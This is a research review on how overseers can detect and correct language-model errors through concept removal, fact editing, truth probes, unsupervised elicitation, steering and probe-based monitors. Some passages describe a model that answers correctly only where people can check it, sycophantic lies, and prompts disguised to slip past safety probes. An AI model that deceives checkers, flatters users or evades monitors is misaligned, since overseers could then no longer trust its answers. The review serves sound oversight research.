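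In a first experiment, the researchers knew the shortcut. For example, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, and no test photograph of a table did. Setting the weight from "dog" to "table" to zero raised average accuracy over ten such scenarios from 65.6% to 68.6%. Also scaling up the remaining weights to compensate raised it to 75.0%. Fine-tuning the model on labelled images from the new setting gave 85.9%, so the better edit achieved about 46% of the gain from fine-tuning.

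In the user study, 30 machine learning researchers and practitioners each edited models for nine scenarios. They saw the ten concepts that contributed most to the affected class and chose which to remove. Nobody told them what the shortcut was, and they saw no accuracy figures until the end. They removed an average of 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds. Random removal and label-guided removal removed the same number of concepts from the same ten. The label-guided version repeatedly dropped the concept whose removal raised test accuracy most.

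| Edit | Accuracy | Gain | Accuracy with extra channel | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | | 64.2% | |
| Random removal | 60.4% | −1.6 | 62.2% | −2.0 |
| Removal by users | 71.9% | +9.9 | 73.6% | +9.4 |
| Label-guided removal | 74.0% | +12.0 | 76.6% | +12.4 |
| Fine-tuning on new images | 82.4% | +20.4 | 85.6% | +21.4 |

The users' choices retained about 82% of the gain from label-guided removal and 49% of the gain from fine-tuning. In models with an extra channel that passes information from the image to the label without going through the concepts (last two columns), they retained 76% and 44%, respectively, perhaps because the channel still carried some of the shortcut.

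Each of the 30 users improved average accuracy across the nine scenarios, but only eight improved accuracy in every scenario. A person who makes a single edit without labels could therefore make the model worse and not find out.

The experimenters gave the users important help by showing them which class had the shortcut. An overseer with a hundred classes would have to inspect them all or have some reason to suspect one. The accuracy figures also cover only images of the affected class. If an edit caused the model to label other objects as keyboards, the figures would not include those errors. Removing concepts at random lowered accuracy, so a general push towards the affected class can't explain the users' success, but the effect on accuracy for other classes remains unknown.

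### Letting an algorithm find the harmful concepts

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (*Intervening in Black Box*, 2025) automated the choice of which concepts to remove. They found the classes that an image classifier most often confused and built a small bottleneck model to imitate it on those classes. For every image in a validation set, they calculated which concepts lowered the score of the true class and which raised the score of a wrong prediction. They deleted the concepts with the worst totals across these images, then trained the original classifier to match the edited bottleneck model on the confused classes while keeping its other predictions.

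The researchers call the method label-free because nobody has to annotate concepts. But it needs the true class of every validation image to find the classes the model confuses and to decide which concepts are harmful. An overseer could use it on new images after preparing it on labelled ones. It would not have helped with the biographies, because gender predicted the right profession for everyone in the labelled data and would have looked like a useful concept.

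Accuracy rose by only 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points across three classifiers and five image collections. The researchers repeated the procedure with randomly chosen concepts.

| Classifier and images | Unedited | Random concepts removed | Harmful concepts removed | Share of gain from random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFResNet50, flowers | 94.28% | 94.72% | 95.36% | 41% |
| NFResNet50, birds | 62.41% | 62.51% | 62.67% | 38% |
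| NFResNet50, aircraft | 64.63% | 64.75% | 64.94% | 39% |
| ViT-Small, flowers | 97.24% | 97.81% | 98.20% | 59% |
| ViT-Small, birds | 74.75% | 75.23% | 75.39% | 75% |
| ViT-Small, aircraft | 69.88% | 69.97% | 70.94% | 8% |

Removing random concepts improved accuracy in all six cases, so part of the benefit probably comes from the extra round of training rather than from choosing the right concepts. Thirty volunteers later agreed that the deleted concepts could apply to both of the classes the model had confused. But they rated concepts the algorithm had already picked, which is easier than finding them.

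### Removing a concept while the model learns

An overseer who controls training can stop a model from learning an unwanted concept. Casademunt and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2025, called concept ablation fine-tuning. At every training step, it subtracts the part of the activations that lies along the concept's directions, both when the model computes its output and when the training procedure works out how to change the weights. Relying on the concept then does little to improve the model's performance in training.

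*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with several others on training data that teaches a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one of its nine set-ups, the data was reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. Training on such advice can make a model harmful in general, which is called emergent misalignment. The aim was for the model to learn to answer in French without becoming harmful.

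The researchers found the directions to remove by training an adapter, a small set of add-on weights, on separate examples of the unwanted trait. The method needs examples of what to avoid, but not a good answer to each training question. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model on data that showed only the wanted trait, which an overseer without good answers could not do.

Averaged over the nine set-ups, concept ablation gave a worse trade-off between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one than the best methods. Those methods do the opposite of ablation by attaching an adapter during training that already produces the unwanted trait. Training then pushes the rest of the model less toward that trait, and the adapter is discarded afterwards. Both approaches use similar examples of the trait, so extra labels don't explain the difference. However, the confidence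 intervals were wide, and results varied a lot between set-ups. For three other methods, the researchers reported the best of several versions in some or all set-ups, which makes concept ablation look slightly worse against those three.

### Rewriting a fact

An overseer needs to know much more to edit a fact than to remove a concept, because editing requires supplying the new answer. The best-known method is ROME, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats one weight matrix W inside a language model as a memory that maps a key representing the subject of a question to a value representing the information the model stores about that subject. As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains, ROME takes the key k for the subject and searches for a value v that makes the model give the new answer. It then adds a matrix Δ to W so that (W +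 Δ)k ≈ v.

The simplest update of this kind is Δ = (v − Wk)kᵀ/(kᵀk). It changes the value for any other key k′ by k′ᵀk/(kᵀk) times the change for k. If a rephrased question produces a key with a ratio of 0.9, its value changes by 90% of the original change. The value for a key perpendicular to k doesn't change. If the key for an unrelated subject has a ratio of 0.3, its value changes by 30% of the original change, which is one way an edit can damage other knowledge.

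The overseer supplies the new answer when editing the model, so the edit is useful only if that answer carries over to other questions. With ROME, this carryover is limited because each edit works in one direction. Teaching a model that Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle doesn't teach it that the Space Needle is Seattle's iconic landmark, so the overseer has to make two edits.

### Tests that supplied the true answer

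Even success at repeating the new answer depended partly on oracle information. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited three language models on questions the models had answered wrongly, such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?" The average success rate of six editing methods was about 96% in the usual tests, but 39% under more realistic conditions.

One reason was teacher forcing. A language model normally writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that under teacher forcing, the test feeds in the question together with the true answer, and the model predicts every token in a single pass. Suppose an edited model would start its answer about Grete Stern with "Pablo". The test ignores this mistake and supplies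 the correct word, "Horacio", before the model predicts the next one. If the model then predicts "Coppola", it gets half the marks, even though on its own it might have followed "Pablo" with "Picasso".

The tests also cut off each answer at the length of the correct one, which hid any text the model wrote beyond that point. Yang and colleagues changed the conditions one at a time for Llama-3-8B on 3,000 questions. FT-M in the table fine-tunes part of the model, and WISE stores edits in a separate memory.

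| Change to the test, each added to those above | ROME | FT-M | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5% | 100% | 90.8% |
| Task instructions precede the question | 93.0% | 93.7% | 83.8% |
| Model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 80.0% | 59.2% |
| Language model judges the whole answer, with no partial marks | 78.3% | 75.1% | 48.2% |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.8% | 10.8% |

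Two of these changes remove oracle information. Removing the true tokens lowers ROME's score by 8 points, and removing the true length lowers it by 23, so the less obvious leak was the larger one. How much of the drop each change seems to cause depends on the order in which the changes are made. Some of what the cut-off hid was fairly harmless. One edited model correctly answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Another turned a right answer into a wrong one by continuing from "April 1st" to "ends at noon on April 2nd".

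The results for rephrased questions are closer to a measure of real gain. After ROME's edits, Llama-3-8B correctly answered 69% of questions in their original wording and 57% of rephrased ones, compared with 99% and 87% on the usual test. Even the 57% may overstate the gain, because the researchers selected questions that the unedited model got wrong in their original wording, and it may already have answered some of the rephrased versions correctly.

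An overseer who corrects factual errors as they are found will edit the same model many times. After 1,000 edits in a row, ROME's success rate under realistic conditions was 0.1% on all three models, and its score for preserving unrelated knowledge was below 3%. FT-M still succeeded on 23% to 53% of the edited questions, but its preservation scores were only 0.4% to 20%. GRACE, which keeps its edits outside the original weights, preserved all the unrelated knowledge tested but corrected at most 2.2% of the questions.

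*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) follows Yang and colleagues in using, as a core measure, answers that the model writes without being given the correct tokens. It notes that teacher forcing can hide damage from large weight changes, because it replaces each wrong token with the correct one before the model predicts the next.

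## Applying signals learned on easy questions to questions nobody can mark

Every method so far has relied on someone who could mark past answers of the relevant kind, or who knew in advance which concept a model should ignore. For some questions, nobody can do either. Suppose a model reports that a piece of code has no security flaw, and the code is too complex for any engineer to check. The overseer has no marked cases of the same difficulty to use for training a probe or measuring how many right answers an edit would spoil. They may still have easier questions that people can mark, and a signal learned on those might carry over to the hard ones.

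Researchers can't score a method on questions that nobody can answer, so they take questions with known answers, hide the answers from the method, and use them only for scoring. This is a fair imitation of working without known answers if the answers don't influence any other step, such as the choice of layer.

### Models trained to make mistakes

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, ran an early experiment of this kind. They trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned Bob. In one of their 12 datasets, the model judges whether a sum is correct. When the prompt mentions Bob, a sum counts as correct if the first digit of its answer is one too high, as in 37 + 15 = 62.

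In each dataset, they called the easiest quarter of the questions easy and the hardest quarter hard, judging difficulty by measures such as the size of the numbers. They trained probes on Alice's easy questions, using the true answers as labels, then tested them on Bob's hard questions, where the model gave Bob's answers.

A probe trained to predict Bob's answers had an average AUROC of 0.53 when used to predict the truth, while a probe trained on true answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best probe trained on easy questions scored 0.79, which closed 75% of the gap between them. Excluding two datasets where the gap was too small for a reliable percentage, the share closed ranged from 40% on science questions to 92% on judging the sentiment of reviews. When the name changed but the questions did not get harder, the best probe closed 89% of the gap.

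On Alice's easy questions, the right answer is also the answer the model is about to give. A probe trained on them could learn to predict either the right answer or the model's output, just as a classifier trained on male professors and female nurses could learn either gender or profession. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well on easy questions as the best layer's probe. An overseer could follow this rule without knowing the answers to the hard questions, but the researchers proposed it partly because they had seen middle layers do better on those hidden answers.

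A detector for unusual cases, built from the probes' scores on Alice's easy questions, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. It did worst on datasets where the model behaved similarly for both names, so it was probably not just detecting the word "Bob". But Bob's answers are sometimes right, so a flagged answer isn't necessarily wrong.

Transfer from easy to hard questions was better in more capable models, which is encouraging for current ones. However, the researchers had trained each model to make the mistakes and to give the right answers for Alice. They acknowledge that a real model might instead use a single mechanism that gives right answers where people can check them and wrong ones elsewhere. A probe trained on easy questions could then learn to track that mechanism instead of the truth. *Split Personality Training* (2026) builds on the quirky-model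 result but replaces the external probe with a second persona, trained inside the model to report the model's knowledge.

### How far a truth signal carries

Later studies tested truth probes on models that nobody had trained to make mistakes. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probes published by Marks and Tegmark in 2023 with a classifier that uses only the wording of each statement. Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements about numbers were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, while the wording-only classifier was 49% accurate. But when the training set contained only "larger than" statements, the probe for a 13-billion-parameter model was just 7% accurate on "smaller than" statements, so it got nearly all of them backwards. The probe for a 70-billion-parameter model was 55% accurate.

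Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, made the questions harder one step at a time. The simplest were statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". Others added a "not", joined two facts, or stated how many cities in a list were in a given country.

In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the simplest statements worked on statements that joined facts but did much worse on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the slightly harder two-city lists still had an AUROC of only 0.57 on five-city lists, while one trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained a usable signal, but an overseer who could mark only the shorter lists would not have found it. In arithmetic, a probe trained on two-operation calculations scored below 0.65 on three-operation ones. With one prompt, even a probe trained on three-operation calculations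 scored only 0.59, so the signal was weak there.

Accuracy on easy questions was also a poor guide to choosing a layer. In layers 4 to 10, the probe trained on simple statements got nearly all of those right but almost every negated statement wrong. Mallen and colleagues' rule of taking the earliest layer that works well would probably have chosen one of these. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and read the activations at the end of each statement, so the signal may transfer better in larger models or in models that write out their reasoning. KAPPA's probes, described earlier, also transferred well between only a few pairs of tasks.

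Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found wider transfer in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, including facts, definitions and events in fiction, worked on the other four. The same probes did little better than guessing on sycophantic lies, in which a model drops its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. Training on every kind of example together, including these lies, solved the problem. But overseers who can't judge an answer can't easily label such lies, and are also unlikely to notice when a model repeats their own mistaken beliefs.

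### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a truth direction with no labels at all. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

1. Write each yes/no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the model's activations for both.
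2. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". This largely removes the effect of the word itself.
3. Fit a probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No". Choose its weights to minimise the average of [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².
4. Answer "Yes" to a question if the average of p₊ and 1 − p₋ is above 0.5.

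The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving every version a probability of 0.5. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels averaged 83.7%. CCS therefore achieved about a quarter of the gain from using labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions in the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

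The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the higher accuracy, which uses one bit of information from the correct answers per test set. They also describe a way to settle this that, in principle, needs no labels. An overseer could instead settle it with a few easy questions, if the direction has the same meaning on hard ones.

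Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) raised a more serious objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proving that a probe can minimize the loss by tracking any yes/no property of the questions. Suppose a probe gives p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 whenever a question mentions an animal, and the reverse whenever it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, but the probe detects only whether an animal is mentioned. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them.

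Experiments suggest that CCS often picks up a prominent feature of the prompt instead of the right answer. In one experiment, prompts about film reviews ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS's accuracy at judging whether a review was positive fell to 50%, and many of the probes instead separated the two words perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. In a subtler version, earlier examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then reproduced her wrong answers about companies, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

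A probe trained with labels worked well in all these experiments. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that adding more consistency conditions would fix the label-free methods, because a model can also represent other people's beliefs, which may be just as consistent as the truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) instead proposes grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately to reduce the influence of distracting features.

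CCS showed another weakness on the quirky models. When Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's easy questions, it closed 54% of the gap on Bob's hard ones. CCS needs no labels, so they could also train it on all the questions, including the hard ones, but it then closed only 15% of the gap.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, got much better results by using a model's predictions instead of a direction in its activations. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another. It maximises αP − I, where P is the sum of the log probabilities of each label given all the others, I is the number of contradictions, and α sets their relative weight. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a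 time and resolves any contradictions. Wen and colleagues then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

The table compares accuracy after training on these labels with accuracy after training on labels from outside the model. The outside labels came from individual human annotators for the task of choosing the better of two replies, and were the datasets' correct answers for the other tasks.

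| Task | CCS | ICM | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematical solutions | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the better reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Guessing an author's gender | Not reported | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The gender task comes closest to a question that overseers can't mark. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, people identified the man's post only 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues doubted their results, so they reran the method on a copy of the data without labels, and a colleague reproduced the findings with separate code. The comparison with CCS is less even because ICM fine-tunes the model, while CCS only reads its activations.

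ICM did no better than guessing when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem favored such poems. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this, proving that such methods succeed when the model's initial expectations are close to the process that generated the data. If a popular belief is wrong but consistent, labels based on it may predict one another very well.

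Simpler methods can do nearly as well. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), repeated fine-tuning without labels on about 2,000 examples recovers 91–99% of the gain from fine-tuning on correct answers. The result doesn't hold with 30,000 examples, probably because that many correct answers teach the model something new, while training without labels can only bring out what it has already learned.

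### When another concept is more prominent than the truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested label-free methods under less favourable conditions. They also tested a probe trained on easy questions (statements about which of two numbers is larger).

In one test, the methods had to identify which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. When the researchers added a character who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

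The researchers also used public statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. Every method's answers matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels when the prompt asked about political leaning, and all but some methods that combined many probes still did so when it asked about accuracy. The label-free probes failed even though the researchers used the true answers to decide which end of each direction meant "true", which an overseer without those answers could not do.

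Having too few examples of one kind also caused problems. An overseer looking for malicious computer commands, for instance, may have almost only harmless examples to learn from. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless, the probe trained on comparing numbers reached an AUROC of 0.87 at spotting malicious commands with Llama 3.1 70B, while no other method exceeded 0.75. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the same method reached only 0.67.

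The methods were also too confident about questions with no right answer. When the researchers mixed mathematics with political opinions, the scores varied almost as much on the opinions as on the mathematics. Combining label-free training with easy labelled questions helped in some tests but not reliably. A limited trial of cluster normalisation didn't change the overall findings. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures like these could go unnoticed in real use, where there are no answers to compare with.

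### Detecting errors and correcting them

A signal that detects errors on unmarked questions may still be useless for correcting them. The steering experiments described earlier showed this even with labelled directions. Of the studies above that look for truth in a model's activations, only two also edit the model along the directions they find, and only one of those scores the edited model against the true answers.

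The other is the quirky-model study, in which Mallen and colleagues reflected the activations across their average, so that a "true" signal became "false" and vice versa. They measured how well the model's output still matched Bob's answers. Using the difference between averages as the direction had a much larger effect than using the directions of ordinary probes. But moving the model away from Bob's answer corrects an error only when Bob is wrong, and spoils a right answer when he is right. The score treats both changes alike, so we can't calculate a correction rate or a disruption rate from it.

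Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions that they had not used to find the directions. For each question, they divided the probability of the right answer by that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while a general truth direction lowered it by about 7%. If the wrong answer starts out twice as likely as the right one, a 5% increase in the ratio still leaves it about 1.9 times as likely. The effect was smallest on questions where the wrong answer was initially more likely, so steering mostly strengthened answers that were already right.

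*AntiPaSTO* (2026) trains the edit itself without labelled answers. The training uses pairs of prompts that differ only in a phrase such as "You are honest", and nobody has to say which reply is better. An overseer could prepare such pairs for any topic, but they describe how the model should behave, not which answer is correct.

An edit that works on easy questions could lower accuracy on hard ones without the overseer finding out. Suppose that on easy questions, as in the earlier example, the edit corrects 24% of errors and spoils 6% of right answers. It then raises accuracy if more than 20% of outputs are wrong. If it corrects only 6% of errors on the hard questions and still spoils 6% of right answers, it raises accuracy there only if more than half of the outputs are wrong. On questions that nobody can mark, the overseer can't measure how many outputs are wrong, how many errors the edit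 corrects, or how many right answers it spoils.

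## Comparing correction with other uses of the same labels

An overseer with labelled past cases could use them for something other than an edit. They could train a probe and use its answer in place of the model's, or use the probe to choose which of the model's answers to withhold or send to a person. They could also train the model further on those cases, which is called fine-tuning. Two other options require no labels: writing a better prompt, or asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. An edit may improve on the unedited model and still do worse than these alternatives.

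A fair comparison gives every method the same labels, amount of computing and access to the model. Voting over ten answers takes about ten times as much computing as producing one edited answer. Steering requires access to activations, which companies that use a model over the internet usually don't have, while prompting and voting work without it. The comparison should also count the same cases for every method, because withholding doubtful answers raises accuracy on the rest but leaves someone to deal with the withheld questions.

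Reading out a probe works well when the probe predicts the answer itself. KAPPA almost never beat the knowledge probe that guided it, and the probe in the triage study classified more messages correctly than the model's replies did. But many probes predict only whether the model's answer is right, so they are more useful for deciding which answers to trust than for supplying answers.

### Occasional errors on medical questions

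In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu compared most of these options on one set of exam questions. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, first answered 10,178 medical training questions ten times each, reasoning step by step. If at least six of the ten answers to a question were right, Liu labelled any wrong answer longer than 200 tokens as "overthinking". These made up 31% of all wrong answers.

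Applying the "overthinking" label requires knowing the true answer. Without it, an overseer could see that seven of ten answers agree, but not that those seven are right. The 200-token minimum also excludes almost nothing, because over 99% of wrong answers were longer than that. In practice, "overthinking" means an occasional error on a question the model usually gets right, whether or not long reasoning caused it.

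A probe could tell these errors from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, against 66.7% for always choosing the more common label. Liu then built steering directions from the training questions and tested 29 configurations on new questions, mostly on the full test set of 1,273. None raised accuracy significantly, and the best gained 1.8 percentage points. Liu describes the overall effect as close to zero, but seven of the 29 significantly lowered accuracy when tested individually. The worst, which used a direction common to all the failure types, lowered it by 12.1 points.

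Steering each question along the direction for its apparent failure type corrected 32% of wrong answers but made 17% of right ones wrong, for a net loss of 0.2 points. The most harmful direction corrected almost as many wrong answers (28%) but made 34% of right ones wrong.

A code fault is an unlikely explanation, because the same code raised refusals on 50 borderline prompts from four to nine. A better objection is that Liu collected the overthinking examples while the model chose its words fairly randomly, but ran the main steering tests with its word choice nearly fixed. With nearly fixed word choice, the model answers most of the overthinking questions correctly, so there were fewer such errors to fix. But when Liu steered the model on 300 questions at the original, more random setting, accuracy fell by 6.7 points.

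Removing the overthinking direction instead of adding it corrected 131 wrong answers but made 177 correct ones wrong, lowering accuracy by 3.6 points. On a sample of 300 questions, removing ten random directions changed accuracy by an average of +0.3 points, so the harm was specific to this direction. Liu suggests that the direction overlaps with ones the model uses to answer questions, or that correct reasoning depends on the direction itself. The paper's abstract calls the removal method LEACE, but the paper uses a simpler method that subtracts a single direction.

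Liu also tried steering only when a probe's estimate of the chance of a correct answer fell below a threshold. On 300 questions, steering without this gate lowered accuracy by 8 points. The best gated version corrected 45 answers and spoiled 37, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The probe was trained on finished answers and worked badly on unfinished ones. With a threshold of 50%, the gate still allowed steering on 93% of tokens.

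Liu got a better result by training a small network to move the activations of overthinking answers towards the average for correct answers, with a penalty for changing activations that were already correct. Unlike a fixed direction, the network can make a different change to each input. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct answers wrong, raising accuracy from 66.8% to 69.7% (p = 0.025). An overseer who doesn't know which answers are wrong would therefore get a net gain of 36 answers, about 26% of the 140 they could gain by editing only the wrong ones.

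This edit corrected 33% of wrong answers and made 12% of right ones wrong. At those rates, it would lower the accuracy of any model that is right more than about 73% of the time. Liu also expects larger models to make fewer errors of this kind, which would leave fewer for the edit to correct.

### Voting, selecting and abstaining

The table sets the edits beside the alternatives that Liu tested on the same 1,273 questions.

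| Method | Needs labelled past cases | Answers generated per question | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the 29 steering configurations | Yes | 1 | +1.8 points (not significant) |
| Removing the overthinking direction | Yes | 1 | −3.6 |
| Learned edit | Yes | 1 | +2.8 |
| Best alternative prompt | No | 1 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Most common of ten answers | No | 10 | +7.4 |
| Probe picks one of ten answers | Yes | 10 | +5.3 |
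| Withholding the least trusted 40% of answers | Yes | 1 | +5.5 on the remaining 60% |

Voting reached 72.7% without using labels, so it did at least as well as the probe's selections, which relied on labels and reached 70.7%. Voting corrects overthinking errors almost by definition, because an error is labeled overthinking only when most of the ten answers are right. It fixed just 18.6% of other errors.

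Much of the benefit comes from the first few extra answers. With three per question, voting reached 69.2% and the probe's selections 70.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. An overseer who can generate three answers per question could do about as well by voting as with the learned edit, without access to the activations. The comparison is slightly uneven because Liu sampled the answers for voting with more randomness than those in the edited runs.

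An oracle that picks the right answer whenever it appears among the ten answers would score 94.2%. This score is a weak guide to what better selection could achieve, because ten random guesses among five options would include the right one 89% of the time.

For abstention, Liu trained a probe to predict whether a finished answer was correct. Keeping the 60% of answers that it scored highest and withholding the rest gave 72.3% accuracy on the answers kept. Based on the reported figures, about 59% of the withheld answers were also right, so the probe withheld half of the errors but also about a third of the right answers.

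Whether that is worthwhile depends on who answers the withheld questions. If a person answers them with accuracy *a*, overall accuracy is 0.6 × 72.3% + 0.4 × *a*. The person has to be right more than 59% of the time to improve on the unedited model, 66% to beat the learned edit and 73% to beat voting. An expert who is always right would bring overall accuracy to 83%, but would have to answer 40% of the questions.

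The probe also did worse on new data. Its AUROC fell from 0.716 on held-out answers from the training questions to 0.610 on the test questions, which Liu attributes mainly to the change in randomness. Two other methods needed no labels. The best measure based on the model's output probabilities scored 0.569. Asking the model to state its confidence scored 0.635, but adding this request to the prompt lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. Few of these signals would justify much trust in a single answer.

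### Prompting and fine-tuning

None of the prompts in Liu's test improved accuracy significantly, and asking the model to criticise and revise its answer lowered accuracy by 5.9 points. Prompting works much better when the overseer can describe the output they want. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested how well different methods make two Gemma models include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in their replies. For each of 500 concepts, they created 144 examples, half of which contained the concept. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on each of three qualities: use of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

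The table compares these scores with how well the same methods detect a concept in text.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | 0.741 | Not tested |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (learned direction) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
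| Probe direction | 0.098 | 0.940 |

With the same labels, a probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for producing it. The methods that steered better were trained directly on replies containing the concept. One of them, LoReFT, counts as fine-tuning in the benchmark, but it learns an edit to the model's activations and doesn't change the weights. LoReFT's better steering fits Liu's finding that a learned edit can succeed where fixed directions fail.

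In an earlier comparison, *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) also found that simple prompts worked better than editing a model's internal concepts. They tried to make four models mention simple topics, such as coffee or snow, in response to open-ended prompts that left room for any topic. Even so, the edits often made the text less coherent.

Newer methods have narrowed the gap. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders because it relied on poor, automatically generated names for their features. They instead matched features to the tags people gave posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Steering with these features did about as well as LoRA but worse than prompting. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more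 useful in research than in products.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) found a task where steering beat prompting. Their method subtracts the average activation over all concepts from the average for the wanted concept. It then filters the difference, keeping only the directions along which activations for the wanted concept vary more than those for the others. This filter removes accidental features of the examples, such as a shared topic. When they deliberately took about 90% of the examples from one topic, the steering score fell by 46% without the filter and 12% with it.

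On AxBench with Llama-3.1-8B, prompting scored 0.97 and steering scored 0.78. On TruthfulQA, steering scored 80.3, prompting 58.7 and the unsteered model 51.8. But Xenos and colleagues tuned the steering for each concept on the evaluation prompts, while prompting used a short instruction. Fixing two of the method's settings in advance lowered its TruthfulQA score only slightly, to 79.9, but the researchers chose the steering strength based on its score.

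Prompting's lead on AxBench matters less for correcting facts, because an overseer can tell a model to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge but can't specify the right diagnosis without knowing it. This lead is more relevant to correcting tone, caution or honesty.

Fine-tuning may also lose its advantage when labels are scarce. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning with steering on 11 tasks, such as writing code in C++ without being asked to. They used up to 200 prompts labelled for the concept to find a fixed direction for each layer, then ten example replies to learn how strongly to steer at each token. The edited activations are h + (w·h + b)d, where h is the original activations, d is the direction, and w and b are learned weights.

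Across four models, this matched or beat LoRA and a version of ReFT, both trained on the same ten replies. The comparison wasn't completely even. Only the steering methods used the 200 concept labels, although these take much less work to produce than full replies. Hsu and colleagues also limited every method to its simplest form, with one learned direction in each place, which may have hurt fine-tuning's performance.

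### Probes as monitors and training rewards

A probe can also help an overseer without editing anything. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has deployed probes informed by this work. Running a probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to have a language model check each request, because the monitored model has already computed the activations the probe reads.

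In the best arrangement, the probe classified the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made fewer errors than the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide. An overseer could send uncertain cases to a person in the same way. However, the probe only has to detect a type of request, which is easier than detecting a wrong answer.

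As in Liu's test, performance dropped under new conditions. A simple linear probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of the attacks in very long ones. A probe that scored each prompt by its most suspicious short stretch of text, instead of averaging over the whole prompt, missed 3%. Kramár and colleagues also tested prompts disguised to get past safeguards, and every method missed at least some of them.

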